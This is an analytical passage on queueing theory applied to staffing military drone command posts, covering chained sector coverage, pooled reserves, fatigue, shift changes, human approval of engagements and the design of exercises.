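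In a command post with six operators and six sectors, a chain would assign each operator two sectors. The first covers sectors 1 and 2, the second covers 2 and 3, and so on to the sixth, who covers 6 and 1. If each sector normally takes 0.6 of one operator's capacity and sector 1 triples to 1.8, its usual operator could not keep up alone. In the chain, the first and sixth operators split sector 1, the fifth takes over sector 6, and the others shift along, so everyone stays below 100 percent. Each operator needs to know two sectors instead of six. But no sector can get more than two operators, so the chain fails if one sector's load passes 2, whereas a full pool could assign all six operators to it.

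Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *On the Power of (Even a Little) Resource Pooling*, studied the other kind of limited sharing, a small common reserve. Their model has many stations, each with its own stream of tasks and its own server. A fraction p of total capacity goes to a central server that always helps the station with the longest queue. In the limit of very many stations, when p is zero, the average queue grows like 1/(1 − r) as utilisation r nears 100 percent. With any fixed p above zero, it grows only like the logarithm of 1/(1 − r).

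| Utilisation | Average queue per station, no central share | With 5 percent central |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 24 |

The central server achieves this by spending all its effort on the longest queues, so very long ones hardly ever form. Simulations with 100 stations came close to the formula. The exact figures don't carry over to a command post, because it has far fewer sectors and five percent of six operators is less than a third of a person. The result also doesn't apply when a surge exceeds total capacity, since Tsitsiklis and Xu assume a load below it. The result does support keeping some operators in reserve for the hours when the staff can cope overall but one sector is falling behind.

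*On the power of (even a little) flexibility in dynamic resource allocation* (Xu, 2014) covers both kinds of partial flexibility, a small share of flexible capacity and many servers with a few skills each. *Heavy-Traffic Universality of Redundancy Systems with Assignment Constraints* (2020) finds that near full load, limited flexibility can match a fully flexible system as long as no local group is overloaded. More flexibility may still help, it adds, when the planner is unsure how the load will divide among the types of job. Planners in war are usually unsure of this, which is a reason for wider overlaps than a factory or a server farm would need.

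Two commanders may not want to merge their posts. *Sharing within limits* (2018) analyses an alternative in which two independent systems each manage their own calls and lend each other only some of their servers. Each commander could, for example, agree to lend two operators and keep the rest.

Air traffic supervisors split sectors when traffic grows and combine them when it falls, which seems to contradict the case for shared queues. But splitting also adds a second controller to airspace that one had handled alone. Controllers cannot share one queue of aircraft either, because the instruction for one aircraft depends on where all the others are, and two people directing traffic independently in the same airspace could steer aircraft into each other. Each split also creates another boundary and more handoffs, which limits how far splitting can go. The practice suggests that images of unrelated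 objects can go to anyone, but referrals about one convoy, or about several drones around the same village, should stay with one person.

### Reserves, fatigue and the change of shift

Reserve operators help less if they are asleep than if they are in the room. The table shows the earlier single post of six, with six more operators joining at different times after the ten-minute surge begins.

| Extra operators start after | Last surge referral waits | Queue cleared, counted from the start |
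|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 min | 14 min |
| 10 minutes | 5 min | 17.5 min |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 min | 21 min |
| 20 minutes | 10 min | 25 min |
| Never | 10 min | 40 min |

People who arrive after 20 minutes are too late to help with the surge itself, although they shorten the recovery. Call-up times have to include finding the person, logging in and getting oriented. At Kandahar in 2010, a fresh captain needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up. For short surges, the useful reserve is therefore someone already in the post who can drop other work. The call-up should follow a fixed trigger, such as ten referrals waiting, so that it doesn't depend on a busy officer noticing the backlog.

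Waking the next shift also leaves it less rested. If tired operators need 20 percent longer for each case, the post of six answers 2.5 referrals a minute instead of 3. On an ordinary day, its utilisation rises from 67 to 80 percent, which seems tolerable. In the ten-minute surge, the last referral would wait 14 minutes instead of 10, and clearing the queue would take 70 minutes instead of 30. Fatigue affects recovery most because recovery depends on the small difference between the rate at which referrals arrive and the rate at which staff can answer them. Tired operators may also make more mistakes, which these figures don't include.

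A shift change also creates a small surge. Suppose that each outgoing operator needs three minutes to brief a successor. If all six change together, nobody answers for three minutes, six referrals build up, and the new shift needs another six minutes to clear them. If they change two at a time, the other four can just keep pace with the normal load. Staggering also means that someone who knows what happened in the last few hours is always present. Open cases need more care than the general briefing, and each should pass to a named successor who accepts it.

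### Who may approve an engagement

Extra operators can identify what a drone has seen, but only a person authorized under the rules of engagement may approve an attack on it. The law of armed conflict also requires those who decide on attacks to take feasible precautions to verify the target. The battle captain does not normally have the authority to approve attacks, so referrals that may lead to one go to a second, much smaller queue.

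Suppose that one referral in ten needs such a decision and that the officer takes three minutes to make it. At the normal 2 referrals a minute, the officer is busy 60 percent of the time. If the post had enough operators to keep up with a surge of 6 a minute, the officer would receive work at 180 percent of capacity, and after ten minutes the last case would wait eight minutes for approval. With only six operators, the officer would just keep up because the operators' own backlog would delay the cases, so doubling the operators would mostly move the queue to the officer.

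Pooling does not automatically extend to approval. An approver in one post may have no authority over the other post's area or the weapons there, so an overflow rule could send a correctly identified target to someone who cannot act on it. Commanders would have to specify in advance, in their orders, who may approve what if a post is overloaded. In a surge, a second approver on call would probably help more than a seventh operator. Shortening the three-minute approval step would be the wrong remedy, because a hurried officer may approve whatever the operator recommends.

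### What an exercise should measure

The examples above use invented numbers, but an exercise can supply real ones. Software should record when each referral arrived, when somebody first opened it, who owned it at each moment, and when the answer reached the platform. A post can use these times to work out its real handling time and whether that time grows when the operator comes from another sector. It should report the time a referral had no owner separately, because an average wait can hide one case that everybody left to somebody else.

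The scenario for an exercise matters as much as the measurements. Some runs should overload one post and others both, because pooling will always look better than it is if only one post surges. The observers should keep measuring until the queue is empty, include the quiet post's referrals, and time the approving officer separately. They should also start at least one surge at a change of shift and one while the reserve is off duty, both without warning.

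Each team should work under both its present arrangement and the proposed one, in varying order, because teams improve with practice. The designers of an exercise know the right answer to every referral, so they can measure errors as well as time. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent, a comparison would need about 435 referrals under each arrangement, or eight ten-minute surges of 60 referrals. It would need more if errors cluster in particular teams. A post that runs only one surge at the end of an annual exercise can measure how long people waited, but it will learn little about error rates.
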